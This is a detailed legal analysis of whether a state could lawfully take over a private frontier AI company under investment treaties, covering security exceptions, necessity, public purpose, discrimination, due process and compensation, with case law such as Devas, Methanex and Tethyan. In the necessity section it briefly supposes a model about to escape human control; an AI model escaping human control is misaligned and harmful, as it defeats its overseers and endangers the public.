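Two tribunals have reviewed the same security decision and reached different results. In January 2005 Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, leased satellite capacity from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. Devas planned to offer high-speed internet over the S-band, a range of radio frequencies. In February 2011 India's Cabinet Committee on Security cancelled the contract, citing the needs of defence, paramilitary forces and public utilities, as well as "societal needs". Three Mauritian companies with shares in Devas sued India under its treaty with Mauritius. Deutsche Telekom, which held an indirect minority stake, sued under India's treaty with Germany.

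India's treaty with Mauritius allows a state to take any action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests". In its *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* (2016), the tribunal, administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, held that the clause was not self-judging, because its wording did not give India the final say. India did not have to prove that cancellation was its only option, since the clause does not mention necessity, but the interest had to be essential, not merely useful. The tribunal accepted that it owed India "a wide measure of deference". An investor challenging a security decision would have to show something like bad faith, lack of authority or a measure unrelated to essential security.

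The evidence that India cancelled the Devas contract for security reasons was mixed. In mid-2010 the Indian press suggested that Devas had obtained the contract improperly, and within weeks the space department began looking for a way to end it. Officials also worried that Devas would have an unfair advantage over other phone companies. They met the investors more than a dozen times without mentioning the plan to cancel. But the military had been asking for S-band capacity since 2004. A 2005 defence paper put the military's needs at 86 megahertz in 2010 and 208 by 2020, while Devas had about 60. No senior official involved in the decision testified, so the tribunal relied mostly on documents. It reasoned that governments often have mixed motives and that what mattered was the decision the cabinet committee had actually taken.

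That decision covered both military and civilian uses, so the majority applied the exception only to spectrum for military and paramilitary forces and treated the rest as taken for ordinary public purposes. India had not made a precise allocation. According to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018), the majority estimated that a reasonable share for essential security would not exceed 60%. India therefore owed compensation for only 40% of the investment, even though the investors had permanently lost all of it. David Haigh, the arbitrator the investors had appointed, dissented. He thought that India had only wanted to end the contract as cheaply as possible and had never worked out how much spectrum the military needed, so the whole cancellation was an expropriation.

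The India–Germany investment treaty protects security measures only "to the extent necessary". As IISD explains in its summary of *Deutsche Telekom v India* (2017), the tribunal did not require an emergency or proof that India had no alternative. But India still had to show that it needed to cancel the contract to protect its essential security, and it failed. The tribunal rejected the defence altogether, so Deutsche Telekom could claim for its whole loss.

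The different wording explains part of this result. The tribunals also disagreed about how to treat a decision with mixed purposes. The *Devas* majority split the cancellation into a security part and a civilian part, whereas the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal judged it as a whole.

Suppose state A transfers every share in company L to the joint project P, which will use 60% of L's capacity for defence and sell the rest commercially. The fund's recovery for its $40 billion stake could then depend almost entirely on the clause in C's treaty with A.

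| Security clause | Example | What the tribunal reviews | Likely compensation for the fund from C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | China-Sweden | No security exception to review | $40 billion |
| "To the extent necessary" | Germany-India | Whether A needed to take L for its security | $40 billion if A fails to show this |
| "Directed to" | Mauritius-India | Which part of the takeover serves essential security | $16 billion if the tribunal follows *Devas* |
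| "Considers necessary" | US-Singapore | Whether A acted in good faith | Nothing, unless A acted in bad faith |
| Tribunal must accept the exception | US-South Korea | Only whether A has invoked it | Nothing |

### Huawei v Sweden

In the pending case *Huawei v Sweden*, a tribunal will judge a security ban under a treaty with no essential security exception. In 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator banned equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from the country's new 5G networks and required operators to remove the Huawei equipment they already used. A Swedish court rejected Huawei's challenge to the ban, and the judge said that only the security police and the military together had a full picture of the threats to Sweden (Jordan Times, *Swedish court confirms Huawei 5G ban*). An appeals court upheld the ban in June 2022 (Mukherjee, 2022).

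By then Huawei had started an ICSID arbitration under the 1982 treaty between China and Sweden. It claims 5.2 billion kronor (about $569 million) for indirect expropriation, unfair treatment and discrimination, according to UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a list of treaty cases involving that country. Huawei calls its exclusion arbitrary and disproportionate, while Sweden argues that it followed the EU's common guidance on 5G security (ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024)). Sweden also asked the tribunal to rule on its objections before hearing the rest of the case, but the tribunal refused because the objections were too closely tied to the merits, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023).

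The tribunal held its hearing in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024 and set a June 2025 deadline for the last filings, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024). No award was known by early December 2026. Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler presides, as she did in *Deutsche Telekom*.

Sweden will probably rely on police powers and on tribunals' tendency to defer to states on security. In *Global Telecom v Canada* (2020), for example, the tribunal deferred heavily to a Canadian security decision that stopped an Egyptian investor from taking voting control of a mobile phone company, as White & Case notes.

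A Danish ruling on similar facts shows that a state may have to pay compensation even for a security measure. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, reports that a Copenhagen court awarded damages to the network operator TDC NET, which had to remove its Huawei equipment. The court held that the removal went beyond regulation. The judgment does not bind arbitral tribunals, because it decided a domestic claim by a Danish company, but investors can cite it.

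### Necessity and the Argentine crisis

A state whose treaty has no security exception can still plead necessity under customary law. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility (2001) requires that the state's act be "the only way" to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and that it not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states concerned. The state cannot use the defence if it contributed to the emergency or if the obligation it broke rules out necessity.

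Showing that the danger was imminent may be A's main difficulty. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), Hungary had abandoned a dam project with Slovakia and pleaded necessity because it feared damage to drinking water and wildlife. The International Court of Justice accepted that a distant danger can be imminent if it is already certain to occur, but held that fear of a possible danger is not enough. Many warnings about AI concern systems that do not yet exist, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A would have a better case if it had discovered that a particular model was about to escape human control.

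The best-known investment cases on necessity arose from Argentina's freeze on gas tariffs. CMS and LG&E, both American investors in Argentine gas companies, sued under the same treaty, and their tribunals had one arbitrator in common. In 2005 the *CMS* tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity. It found that the crisis was severe but fell short of total collapse, that Argentina had other options, and that Argentina's own policies had contributed to the crisis. In 2006 the *LG&E* tribunal accepted the plea because it considered the threat to public order and the economy serious enough. It excused Argentina from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, but held it liable for unfair treatment outside that period.

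The *CMS* and *LG&E* tribunals also disagreed about whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must compensate the investor. Article 27 of the ILC Articles on State Responsibility leaves that question open. The *CMS* tribunal thought Argentina would have had to pay even if its plea had succeeded, because necessity does not shift the cost to the investor. The *LG&E* tribunal made the investor bear its own losses during the emergency. In *Gabčíkovo*, Hungary had accepted that necessity would not free it from compensating its treaty partner.

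The position is clearer when a treaty exception applies. In 2007 an ICSID committee reviewing the *CMS* award criticised the tribunal for confusing the treaty's security clause with customary necessity, though it had no power to annul the award for that error. It explained that the treaty's promises do not apply while a security clause does, so the state has not breached the treaty and owes no compensation. The *Devas* tribunal extended this reasoning to a permanent taking.

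The customary defence of necessity would help A much less with a permanent takeover, because the excuse ends when the emergency does. A might justify shutting down L's data centres for a few weeks while it dealt with a dangerous model. To justify giving L to P permanently, it would have to show that no pause, licence or inspection regime would be enough. If A had subsidised L or bought its models, the fund could also argue that A contributed to the danger.

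### The argument for ending private AI development without paying

The argument that A can end private frontier AI development without compensating anyone has five premises:

1. Private development of frontier AI seriously endangers the public.
2. Protecting the public from that danger is a legitimate aim of regulation.
3. Ending private development is a reasonable and proportionate way to achieve it.
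4. A acts in good faith, does not discriminate, follows a fair procedure and has not promised L that it could continue.
5. A measure that meets these conditions is not expropriation, however much the investors lose.

If all five premises hold, A owes no compensation for expropriation. Few would dispute that protecting the public is a legitimate aim. Whether the danger exists is a question of fact, and proportionality depends on what milder measures could achieve. The main legal disagreement is over the fifth premise. *Methanex* and *Saluka* support it, *Tecmed* makes it depend on proportionality, and *Santa Elena* rules it out when the state takes title. If the argument succeeds, the fund could still claim unfair treatment, as the investor did in *Saluka*.

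The argument is strongest if A bans frontier training for everyone, including governments. Suppose the ban cuts L's value by 90%, as a strict cap on training compute might, and leaves the fund with $4 billion. A gains no business or technology, and no competitor takes L's place. The case would look much like *Methanex*, except that Methanex had not lost almost all of its investment. The fund would reply that a sudden loss of $36 billion is one of the "rare circumstances" in the American formula, especially if A gave L no time to adapt.

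Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that even a general ban can be expensive. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants by 2022. The Swedish state-owned utility Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty. The case ended in a settlement, which UNCTAD puts at €1.425 billion, so the tribunal never decided whether the phase-out was an expropriation. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had ruled in 2016 that it was not expropriation under German law because the state had not acquired the plants, but that the utilities were entitled to relief for some of the electricity they could no longer produce.

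A ban on private companies alone, with P continuing to train models, is harder to justify. A could no longer argue that frontier AI is too dangerous to build, and would have to show that private development is more dangerous than P's, for instance because competition makes companies cut corners or because P protects its models better against theft. This is plausible, since states already reserve some dangerous activities for themselves. But the state may still have to pay the companies it excludes. When the United States placed atomic energy under government control in 1946, it revoked private patents on atomic weapons and promised their owners just compensation.

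A tribunal would also consider how P uses its monopoly. If P does only defence work and safety research, A can credibly claim a security purpose. If P sells AI services to L's former customers, the ban looks more like a way to take over L's market. In *S.D. Myers*, Canada said it had closed its border to toxic waste exports to protect the environment, but the tribunal found that the main aim was to protect Canadian waste companies from American competition.

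The argument is weakest if A combines the ban with a transfer of L's assets to P. Preventing L from training new models removes the danger from L whether or not P receives anything. The transfer gives P chips, contracts and models that it would otherwise have to buy or build. One purpose of compensation is to stop governments from acquiring things for the public at a few owners' expense. If A were concerned only with safety, it could delete the most dangerous weights and let L sell its chips for other uses, such as weather forecasting. The transfer is also a direct taking, whereas the American formula on public welfare regulation covers only indirect expropriation.

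A could reply that states sometimes use their police powers to take property without paying for it. They confiscate illegal drugs and weapons, and in *Saluka* the administrator of IPB, a Czech bank, transferred its whole business to a competitor. But customs officers normally destroy the drugs they seize, and IPB was close to collapse. A might be able to hold L's weights in safe custody without paying while it decided whether to delete them. But once P started running the models for its own purposes, A could no longer plausibly claim that the seizure kept a dangerous object out of use.

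The distinction between banning and acquiring matters much less under an essential security exception. In *Devas*, India took back spectrum for its own armed forces, and the majority excused 60% of the taking because of that use. If C's treaty with A has such a clause, A would do better to emphasise P's defence work than to present the takeover as ordinary regulation. States sometimes pay even when they remove an investor for security reasons. When Britain excluded the Chinese company CGN from the Sizewell C nuclear project, it paid CGN about £100 million, which Wolters Kluwer suggests may have avoided an unlawful expropriation.

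### Evidence of danger and the companies' own warnings

A's case would be much stronger if it had gathered its evidence before acting. California commissioned a University of California study of the petrol additive, put it through peer review and held public hearings before it announced the ban. The *Methanex* tribunal accepted the study as serious science even though Methanex's experts disagreed with parts of it. Uruguay could cite the World Health Organization and a treaty on tobacco control. A would want similar support from independent tests of L's models, and records showing that it had considered licensing, inspections or a temporary pause and explaining why it rejected them. If P were to continue the same work, A would also need evidence that P could do it more safely.

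Some of this evidence would be secret, including intelligence about attempts to steal model weights. Many security clauses allow a state to withhold information whose disclosure would harm its security. The Swedish court deferred to the security services, which suggests that other judges may do the same, and the *Devas* tribunal accepted much of India's defence without hearing from the officials who had made the decision. But if a clause requires the state's action to be necessary, a state that withholds its best evidence may fail to prove its case.

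A could use AI companies' own warnings as evidence. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that mitigating the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. If L's chief executive had signed something similar, A would cite it to show that the danger was not a pretext. A would also argue that the fund should have expected strict regulation, much as Methanex should have, because it invested in a company that publicly described its own technology as dangerous. Such warnings may also lower the price that buyers would pay for L, and so reduce any compensation.

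L could answer that most such warnings concern future models and apply to every developer, including governments. Someone who calls for regulation has not agreed to a takeover without payment. L could also produce its own safety tests to show that its current models did not pose the danger A alleged. If P kept L's researchers and trained more powerful models, the fund could cite the same warnings against A.

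The fund could also use A's past conduct against it. If A's ministries had bought L's models and urged the company to build faster, the fund could cite the Nicaragua judgment and ask what had changed by the day of the takeover.

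## Public purpose, equal treatment and fair procedure

If A has no defence, its takeover of L is an expropriation, but it may be lawful if it meets the treaty's conditions. The US Model BIT requires a public purpose, no discrimination, due process of law, and prompt, adequate and effective compensation. Reinisch found in *Standards of Investment Protection* (2008) that some treaties leave out due process. A state that pays in full but fails to meet one of the other conditions still violates the treaty.

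### Public purpose

Tribunals seldom question a government's reasons for taking property. In *Goetz v Burundi* (1998), the tribunal said it would not replace the government's view of the national interest with its own unless the government had made an error of fact or law, abused its power or clearly misunderstood the issue. The arbitrator in *LIAMCO v Libya* (1977), a claim by an American oil company, even thought a nationalisation could be lawful without a public purpose. Most tribunals require one, but legal writers don't regard the requirement as much of an obstacle.

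Hungary failed to meet the public purpose requirement in *ADC v Hungary* (2006). Two Cypriot companies had invested about $16.8 million in a project to renovate and run terminals at Budapest airport. Hungary changed the law in December 2001 and took over the terminals within weeks. Hungary said it was bringing its transport rules into line with EU law and protecting the state's strategic interests, but the ICSID tribunal found that it had substantiated neither reason. The tribunal required "some genuine interest of the public" and said that merely mentioning the public interest could not create one. It also noted that Hungary had since privatised the airport in a $2.26 billion deal with the British operator BAA. Reinisch warns against reading too much into the case, because the later sale made the lack of a public interest unusually obvious.

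At the end of November 1971, Iran occupied three islands in the Persian Gulf that were nominally under British protection. Libya blamed Britain for failing to prevent this and nationalised BP's Libyan oil interests a week later. The arbitrator in *BP v Libya* (1973) held that Libya had acted "for purely extraneous political reasons" and that the taking was unlawful. A government that seized an AI company's shares to punish the shareholders' home state over a trade dispute would risk the same finding.

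A could probably convince a tribunal that safety or defence was a genuine purpose if it had evidence of the danger. Its case would be weaker if another company profited from the takeover. For example, P might hire one of L's competitors as its contractor, as Forethought's plan would allow, and give it L's weights and chips. The fund from C could then cite *LETCO v Liberia* (1986). Liberia had cancelled a timber company's concession and given parts of it to other foreign companies. The tribunal heard that these companies were run by "good friends" of the Liberian authorities, and it found no genuine public purpose.

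A could reply that private companies often carry out public tasks. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of James and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986), landlords challenged a British law that let long-term tenants buy their homes from them. The court accepted that a transfer from one private owner to another can serve the public interest, and found no violation. A's argument would be stronger if P kept ownership of the weights and chose its contractor through an open competition.

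### The "internal needs" clause

The *Agreement concerning the Promotion and Reciprocal Protection of Investments* between Britain and China (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1986) is stricter, allowing a state to expropriate only for "a public purpose related to the internal needs" of that state. Britain uses the same phrase in its model treaty and in many of its BITs. Reinisch also cites the 1995 agreement between France and Hong Kong, and China's treaty with Denmark has nearly identical wording. American treaties generally require only a public purpose, so the phrase would matter most if Britain were one of the states taking over L or its subsidiary.

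Keeping British Steel's last two blast furnaces open clearly relates to a domestic need under this wording. According to Wolters Kluwer, closing them would have left Britain as the only G20 country unable to make virgin steel. It is less clear whether a state meets its own needs by handing a company to an international body, and no known award has decided this.

The fund from C would argue that "internal needs" must add something to "public purpose", because otherwise the negotiators would have had no reason to include it. On this reading, the state must need the property for itself. But P belongs to several states, and its other members would help decide how L's models were used. If P's founders described its aim as protecting humanity, the fund would quote them as evidence that the expropriation did not serve the state's internal needs.

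This argument would be stronger against B. Under Forethought's plan, the eight founding states other than the United States would each have 6% of the votes on average. If B had 6% and gave P the $20 billion subsidiary, it would be handing a laboratory on its own territory to a body it could not control. If B did this mainly because A had asked, the need would look like A's.

A would reply that the clause concerns the purpose of the taking and does not restrict who receives the property. A dangerous AI model threatens people in A as much as anyone else, and states often meet domestic needs through international bodies, such as military alliances. The phrase would still have an effect under this reading, because it would exclude a taking like Libya's, which was motivated by a foreign policy dispute.

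*South American Silver v Bolivia* (2018) gives A some support. The treaty between Britain and Bolivia requires an expropriation to have a social benefit related to the state's internal needs. Bolivia took back a British investor's mining concessions after a conflict with Indigenous communities. The conflict had led to marches, violence and deaths, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Case No. 2013-15 Award*. The investor said that Bolivia had invented its concern for Indigenous rights afterwards. But as IISD explains, the tribunal did not require Bolivia to have used particular wording about human rights when it took the concessions. It accepted that ending the conflict met a domestic need.

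The broader reading seems better, since the clause requires only that the purpose be "related to" internal needs. But a state relying on that reading should be able to show what it would get from P. For example, A might obtain guaranteed access to P's models for its hospitals and armed forces. B would need such guarantees even more, because it could not count on winning a vote.

An investor may also have trouble getting a tribunal to decide the question, because the arbitration clause in the treaty between Britain and China is limited. If a tribunal took as narrow a view of that clause as the *AsiaPhos* tribunal took in its case, the investor's home state could still raise the issue in arbitration between the two governments, which the treaty provides for separately.

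### Equal treatment

A would face the least risk of a discrimination claim if it expropriated every company above a technical threshold, such as training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Foreign and domestic owners would then lose their companies on the same terms. L might object if it were the only company above the threshold, but Reinisch points out that almost any expropriation targets a specific group of owners. A would break the rule against discrimination only if it had no reasonable basis for its choice.

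Kuwait nationalised the concession of Aminoil, an American oil company, but not that of Arabian Oil, another foreign company. The tribunal in *Aminoil* (1982) found adequate reasons for the difference, and nobody had suggested that Kuwait chose Aminoil because it was American. State A could similarly expropriate developer L but not a developer whose models were far less capable.

Taking only foreign-owned companies is much riskier. In *Eureko v Poland* (2005), a Dutch company had bought shares in a Polish insurer, and Poland then refused to hold a promised public offering of more shares. The tribunal called the refusal "clearly discriminatory", noting that ministers had said they wanted to keep the insurer under majority Polish control. A would have the same problem if it took the two funds' shares in L, together worth $80 billion, and left the domestic shareholders with theirs.

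A might still justify this on security grounds. The American Law Institute's restatement of US foreign relations law, which Reinisch cites, suggests that a distinction may be reasonable if it is rationally related to a state's security or economic policies. A would need evidence about the particular owner, such as evidence that the fund from C had tried to obtain L's weights for its government, because a general preference for domestic owners would not be enough.

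The *ADC* tribunal took a broader view of discrimination. Hungary argued that it could not have discriminated because the airport had no other foreign operator to compare with the investors. The tribunal instead compared the foreign investors with the operator Hungary had appointed, and found discrimination. Reinisch doubts this reasoning, since Hungary seems to have wanted the airport back whatever the investors' nationality. If tribunals applied the *ADC* reasoning to AI, almost any takeover for P's benefit could count as discriminatory, because P would always receive better treatment than the foreign shareholders it replaced.

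### Paying foreign shareholders more than nationals

A might want to save money by paying its own nationals less than foreigners. Suppose domestic investors own the other 90% of L, worth $720 billion. If A paid them 60% of that value, it would save $288 billion, while the fund from C would still receive its full $40 billion.

The European Court of Human Rights considered whether such a difference can be lawful in *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986). Britain had nationalised its aerospace and shipbuilding companies in 1977. It based compensation on what their shares had been worth between September 1973 and February 1974, although retail prices rose by about 80% between January 1974 and April 1977. The former owners of one shipbuilder, Brooke Marine, valued the company at £5 million but settled for £1.8 million. They and other owners argued that the European Convention on Human Rights entitled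 them to the full compensation they said international law guaranteed to foreigners.

In *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that the general principles of international law on taking property, to which the Convention refers, protect only foreigners. The court gave two reasons why a state may treat foreigners better than nationals. Foreigners have usually had no part in electing the legislature that takes their property, and there may be good reason to ask nationals to bear a greater burden in the public interest. The court added that nationals must normally receive an amount reasonably related to the property's value. But a government may pay less than full market value when it nationalises an industry, and the court would intervene only if the terms were "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

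The judgment worried some British politicians. Lord Harris of High Cross asked whether it set a precedent for the expropriation of British-owned assets abroad (Hansard, 1986). It would be a poor precedent, because the court's reasoning depended on the owners being nationals of the state that took their property.

*Lithgow* does not require A to pay its nationals less, and A's own constitution may forbid paying them less. If A were the United States, the Fifth Amendment would entitle American shareholders to just compensation too. The treaty between Britain and China, by contrast, expressly treats foreign shareholders separately. If a state takes the assets of a local company, it must ensure reasonable compensation for shareholders from the other country, but the treaty does not require the same for domestic shareholders.

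The judgment also does not justify paying foreigners less than nationals. If A paid domestic shareholders in full and the fund from C only $24 billion, the fund would have a straightforward discrimination claim. Paying the fund from D less than the fund from C is harder to assess. D could object that A was discriminating between foreigners, and A would answer that it had a treaty with C but not with D.

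### Fair procedure when a government acts quickly

Treaties rarely define due process. Some require only that the state follow its own law, while others give the investor a right to have an independent body review the expropriation and the valuation. The *ADC* tribunal read a bare reference to due process as requiring "reasonable advance notice, a fair hearing and an unbiased and impartial adjudicator". Hungary passed its law on 18 December 2001 and ended the investors' contracts from 1 January 2002. Hungary argued that the legislative process had been public and that the investors could have gone to its Constitutional Court, but the tribunal was not persuaded that they had any real way to challenge the takeover.

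Britain acted even faster at British Steel. Parliament returned from its Easter holiday on 12 April 2025, and the bill giving the government control became law the same day. The treaty between Britain and China does not require advance notice, so speed alone probably would not breach it. The treaty does entitle the investor to a prompt review of its case and of the valuation by a court or another independent authority. British courts can review decisions that ministers make under an Act of Parliament, although they cannot strike down the Act itself.

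A would have a better reason than Hungary did for keeping its plans secret. If it gave L a month's notice, someone could copy the weights to another country or delete them. But this risk is mostly gone once A controls L's computers. A could begin with a temporary order securing the weights, give the shareholders its reasons within days, and wait for a court to hear their objections before it transferred any shares. The *ADC* tribunal's standard allows for this, because it covers objections to measures "already taken or about to be taken". A would find it much harder to justify an immediate and permanent transfer with no hearing afterwards.

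Some of A's evidence would be secret. A judge could examine it in a closed hearing, perhaps with a security-cleared lawyer representing the shareholders. The judge would have to be independent of both A's government and P. A law that let P decide objections to its own takeover would almost certainly fail the *ADC* test.

If a company has many shareholders, A might prefer one collective procedure for settling compensation. Britain did this in 1977 by having a single representative negotiate for each company's shareholders. The majority in *Case of Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986) accepted the arrangement, but Russo and Spielmann dissented in part because it left the largest shareholder in the company Kincaid without access to a court. A foreign fund could have a stronger objection than that shareholder did, because the treaty between Britain and China gives the right of review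 to "the national or company affected", which suggests that each investor may bring its own case.

### Which failures make a taking unlawful

Under most treaties, a state must meet every condition, so a taking is unlawful if it lacks a genuine public purpose, discriminates without good reason or leaves the investor no fair chance to challenge it. Hungary broke all of these conditions and paid nothing. *Tribunal finds expropriation of investment by Bolivia due to non-payment of compensation* (Menon, 2019) reports that the tribunal was satisfied with Bolivia's purpose and procedure and found that it had broken only the requirement to pay compensation. In a separate opinion, available on italaw, one arbitrator thought that Bolivia had broken the other conditions too.

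Tribunals often don't need to decide whether a state's purpose was genuine. In *Siemens v Argentina*, the tribunal thought the public purpose behind the cancelled identity-card contract was questionable, but left the point open because Argentina had paid no compensation. The conditions other than compensation would matter more if A offered the fund from C a fair price, since they would then be the fund's only grounds for calling the takeover unlawful. A finding that it was unlawful could also increase the damages.

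D would have fewer arguments if it took up its fund's claim, because it would have to rely on customary law. Custom clearly prohibits discriminatory takings, and most authorities agree that it requires a public purpose. Reinisch is less certain that it requires due process. If A took L for a genuine purpose and treated all shareholders alike, D might struggle to show that a rushed procedure alone made the takeover unlawful.

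## How compensation is set

Most investment treaties entitle the fund from C to the fair market value of its stake, meaning the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither is forced to trade. The fund owns 5% of a company worth $800 billion, and 5% of that is $40 billion, but a tribunal could award much less or about twice as much, depending on the valuation date it chooses, what it believes about L's future and whether the takeover was lawful.

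### The Hull formula and its rivals

After its revolution, Mexico broke up large estates, and from 1927 it took many American-owned farms. In 1938 it nationalised the foreign oil companies. Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, wrote to the Mexican government that summer that no government may expropriate private property "without provision for prompt, adequate, and effective payment therefor". Lawyers still call this standard the Hull formula.

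Eduardo Hay, Mexico's foreign minister, denied that international law contained any such rule for general reforms like land redistribution. He said Mexico would pay, but would decide when and how under its own law. In November 1938 the two governments agreed that Mexico would pay for the farms in annual instalments, without settling the legal question.

Many newly independent states later took Mexico's side. In 1962 the UN General Assembly declared in resolution 1803 that owners of nationalised property should receive "appropriate compensation" under the state's own rules and international law. The United States voted for the resolution and maintained that "appropriate" meant prompt, adequate and effective. In 1974 the Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6. The Charter's compensation clause dropped international law as a standard, let the state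 weigh whatever circumstances it considered relevant, and normally left disputes to that state's courts. The United States, Britain and West Germany were among the six that voted against it.

René-Jean Dupuy, the arbitrator in *Texaco v Libya* (1977), treated the 1962 resolution as a statement of customary law because both rich and poor countries had supported it. He did not treat the Charter's compensation clause as customary law, since most industrialised countries had opposed it or abstained.

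Customary international law on compensation is still not entirely settled. In *Sedco v Iran* (1986), an American drilling company's claim, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal required full compensation for the taking of a single company. It left open whether a state might pay less when it nationalises a whole industry. This matters to D's fund, which no treaty protects. If P absorbed every frontier AI company in A, A could argue that it had nationalised an industry and therefore owed the fund less than $40 billion.

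Investors protected by a treaty rarely face this argument. Many of the states that voted for the Charter later signed treaties containing the Hull formula or something very close to it. Andrew Guzman attributed this to competition in *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them* (1998). He argued that developing countries were better off resisting the formula together, but each could draw investment away from the others by accepting it.

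Some treaties use milder wording than the Hull formula. The treaty between Britain and China requires "reasonable compensation" but, as Wolters Kluwer notes, defines this as the investment's "real value" plus interest. The state must pay without undue delay and in a form that the owner can use and transfer abroad. These terms seem to differ little from the Hull formula in practice.

### Prompt, adequate and effective payment

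Payment can come after the day of the taking and still be prompt, because someone has to value the company first. Tribunals disagree about whether a taking is unlawful when the state accepts a duty to pay but has not yet paid. In *Tidewater v Venezuela* (2015), a case about American-owned boats that served oilfields, the tribunal held that a dispute over the amount does not by itself make a taking unlawful. But the tribunal in *South American Silver v Bolivia* found a breach because Bolivia had not paid.

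Interest compensates the owner for waiting. If A pays for the fund's $40 billion stake five years late, interest at 5% compounded annually brings the total to about $51 billion, while simple interest would bring it to $50 billion. The gap widens with time. In *Santa Elena*, the tribunal valued the estate Costa Rica had expropriated at $4.15 million as of 1978, and most of the $16 million it awarded in 2000 was compound interest. Tribunals used to prefer simple interest, but many now award compound interest because an investor who had received the money on time could have reinvested it. Treaties seldom fix the rate. The American model treaty requires only that it be "commercially reasonable". At 2%, the fund would receive about $44 billion.

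Adequate compensation is the market value of what the state took. L may be worth far more than $800 billion to A, for instance because its models protect the power grid, but A owes only what an ordinary buyer would pay. The fund might ask for more than the market price of its shares, because buyers of whole companies usually pay a premium for control and P is acquiring all of L. A 25% premium would raise the fund's claim from $40 billion to $50 billion. A would answer that the fund owned only 5% of L and so had no control to sell.

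Payment is effective if the owner can spend it. The US Model BIT requires compensation to be "fully realizable and freely transferable", and it protects the investor against exchange-rate losses if the state pays in a currency that is not freely usable. The International Monetary Fund recognises five currencies as freely usable: the US dollar, the euro, the renminbi, the yen and the pound.

A might prefer not to pay cash, since buying out every shareholder in L would cost $800 billion. Governments have often paid former owners in bonds, as Britain did when it nationalised its shipbuilders in 1977. Bonds could satisfy a treaty if the fund could sell them immediately for $40 billion. But 20-year bonds with a face value of $40 billion that paid 2% a year would be worth only about $25 billion if similar bonds paid 5%. The World Bank's non-binding 1992 guidelines on foreign investment accept instalments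 over up to five years from a state with a severe shortage of foreign currency, but a rich country could hardly rely on that exception.

Shares in P would be harder to defend as compensation than bonds. Forethought's plan lets companies buy non-voting equity in the project, whereas a compulsory exchange would give the fund no choice. P would have no record of profits, and its member governments could cut its profits by putting safety or cheap access first. The fund might accept the shares if it thought P would become more valuable than L. If it refused, A could reduce the legal risk by promising to buy the shares back for $40 billion in cash on request.

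### The valuation date and news of the taking

Treaties generally require compensation to be based on the investment's value immediately before the taking, disregarding any change in price caused by news of the plan. Otherwise a government could announce a takeover, wait for the shares to fall and pay the lower price.

Suppose a newspaper learns of the negotiations between A and B, and L's value drops by 30% to $560 billion before A takes the shares. The fund's stake would then sell for $28 billion, but A would still owe $40 billion.

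A would look for other causes of the fall. If AI shares in general had lost 10% over the same weeks because of disappointing sales, A could argue that L's value would have fallen by 10% anyway and that A therefore owed $36 billion. Economists normally test such claims by comparing the company with similar ones that the news did not affect. That would be difficult here, because a plan to absorb every leading AI company would depress all their shares at once.

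The rules are less clear about vague political risk. Investors may already pay a little less for L because politicians talk about nationalising AI companies. The treaty between Britain and China excludes events after an "impending expropriation became public knowledge", but a general debate probably does not count as an impending expropriation. Tribunals have also split over whether to reduce a company's value for the risk that its host state will seize it. The tribunal that decided ExxonMobil's claim against Venezuela in 2014 made the reduction because a real buyer would have considered the risk. In the same year, the tribunal in *Gold Reserve v Venezuela*, a mining case, refused, reasoning that a state should not pay less for property because it is willing to break treaties.

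A creeping expropriation also complicates the choice of valuation date, because L may be worth little by the last step. Reisman and Sloane argued in *Indirect Expropriation and Its Valuation in the BIT Generation* (2004) that tribunals should separate the valuation date from the date the expropriation became complete. Under that approach, the fund could ask for L's value before the first restriction if it proved that the restrictions were part of the expropriation.

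### Market prices, profit forecasts and money spent

A market price is usually the best evidence of value. In *Crystallex v Venezuela* (2016), the tribunal valued a Canadian company's gold project using the company's share price and, separately, the prices of comparable companies, then averaged the two results and awarded $1.2 billion. The *CME* tribunal relied heavily on the price that another broadcaster had agreed to pay for CME a few months before the Czech television station lost its business.

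If L were unlisted, a tribunal could estimate its value from its latest funding round. But investors in such rounds often receive the right to be repaid before other shareholders, which makes their shares worth more than ordinary ones. Multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares can therefore overstate the company's value.

If the company has no reliable market price, a tribunal may forecast its profits and convert them into a present value, a method called discounted cash flow. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose an expert expects L to earn $40 billion next year and 5% more every year after that. If buyers want an annual return of 10%, L is worth $40 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $800 billion. If they want 12% because AI is risky, L is worth about $571 billion, and the fund's stake drops to $28.6 billion.

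Tribunals have often refused to use forecasts for businesses without a record of profits. Metalclad asked for about $90 million based on expected profits, but its landfill had never opened, so the tribunal awarded roughly what the company had spent. Wena's tribunal also rejected its forecasts, because Wena had run one of its two hotels for less than eighteen months and had not finished renovating the other.

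In *Tethyan v Pakistan* (2019), the tribunal awarded about $4.1 billion for a mine that had not been built, and interest raised the total to about $5.8 billion. Tethyan, a joint venture between the Canadian company Barrick Gold and the Chilean company Antofagasta, had spent about $220 million on Reko Diq, a large copper and gold deposit in the province of Balochistan. The provincial government refused it a mining lease in 2011. The tribunal based the award on a forecast of the mine's cash flows over 56 years. It relied on a forecast because Tethyan had a detailed feasibility study and copper and gold have a world market.

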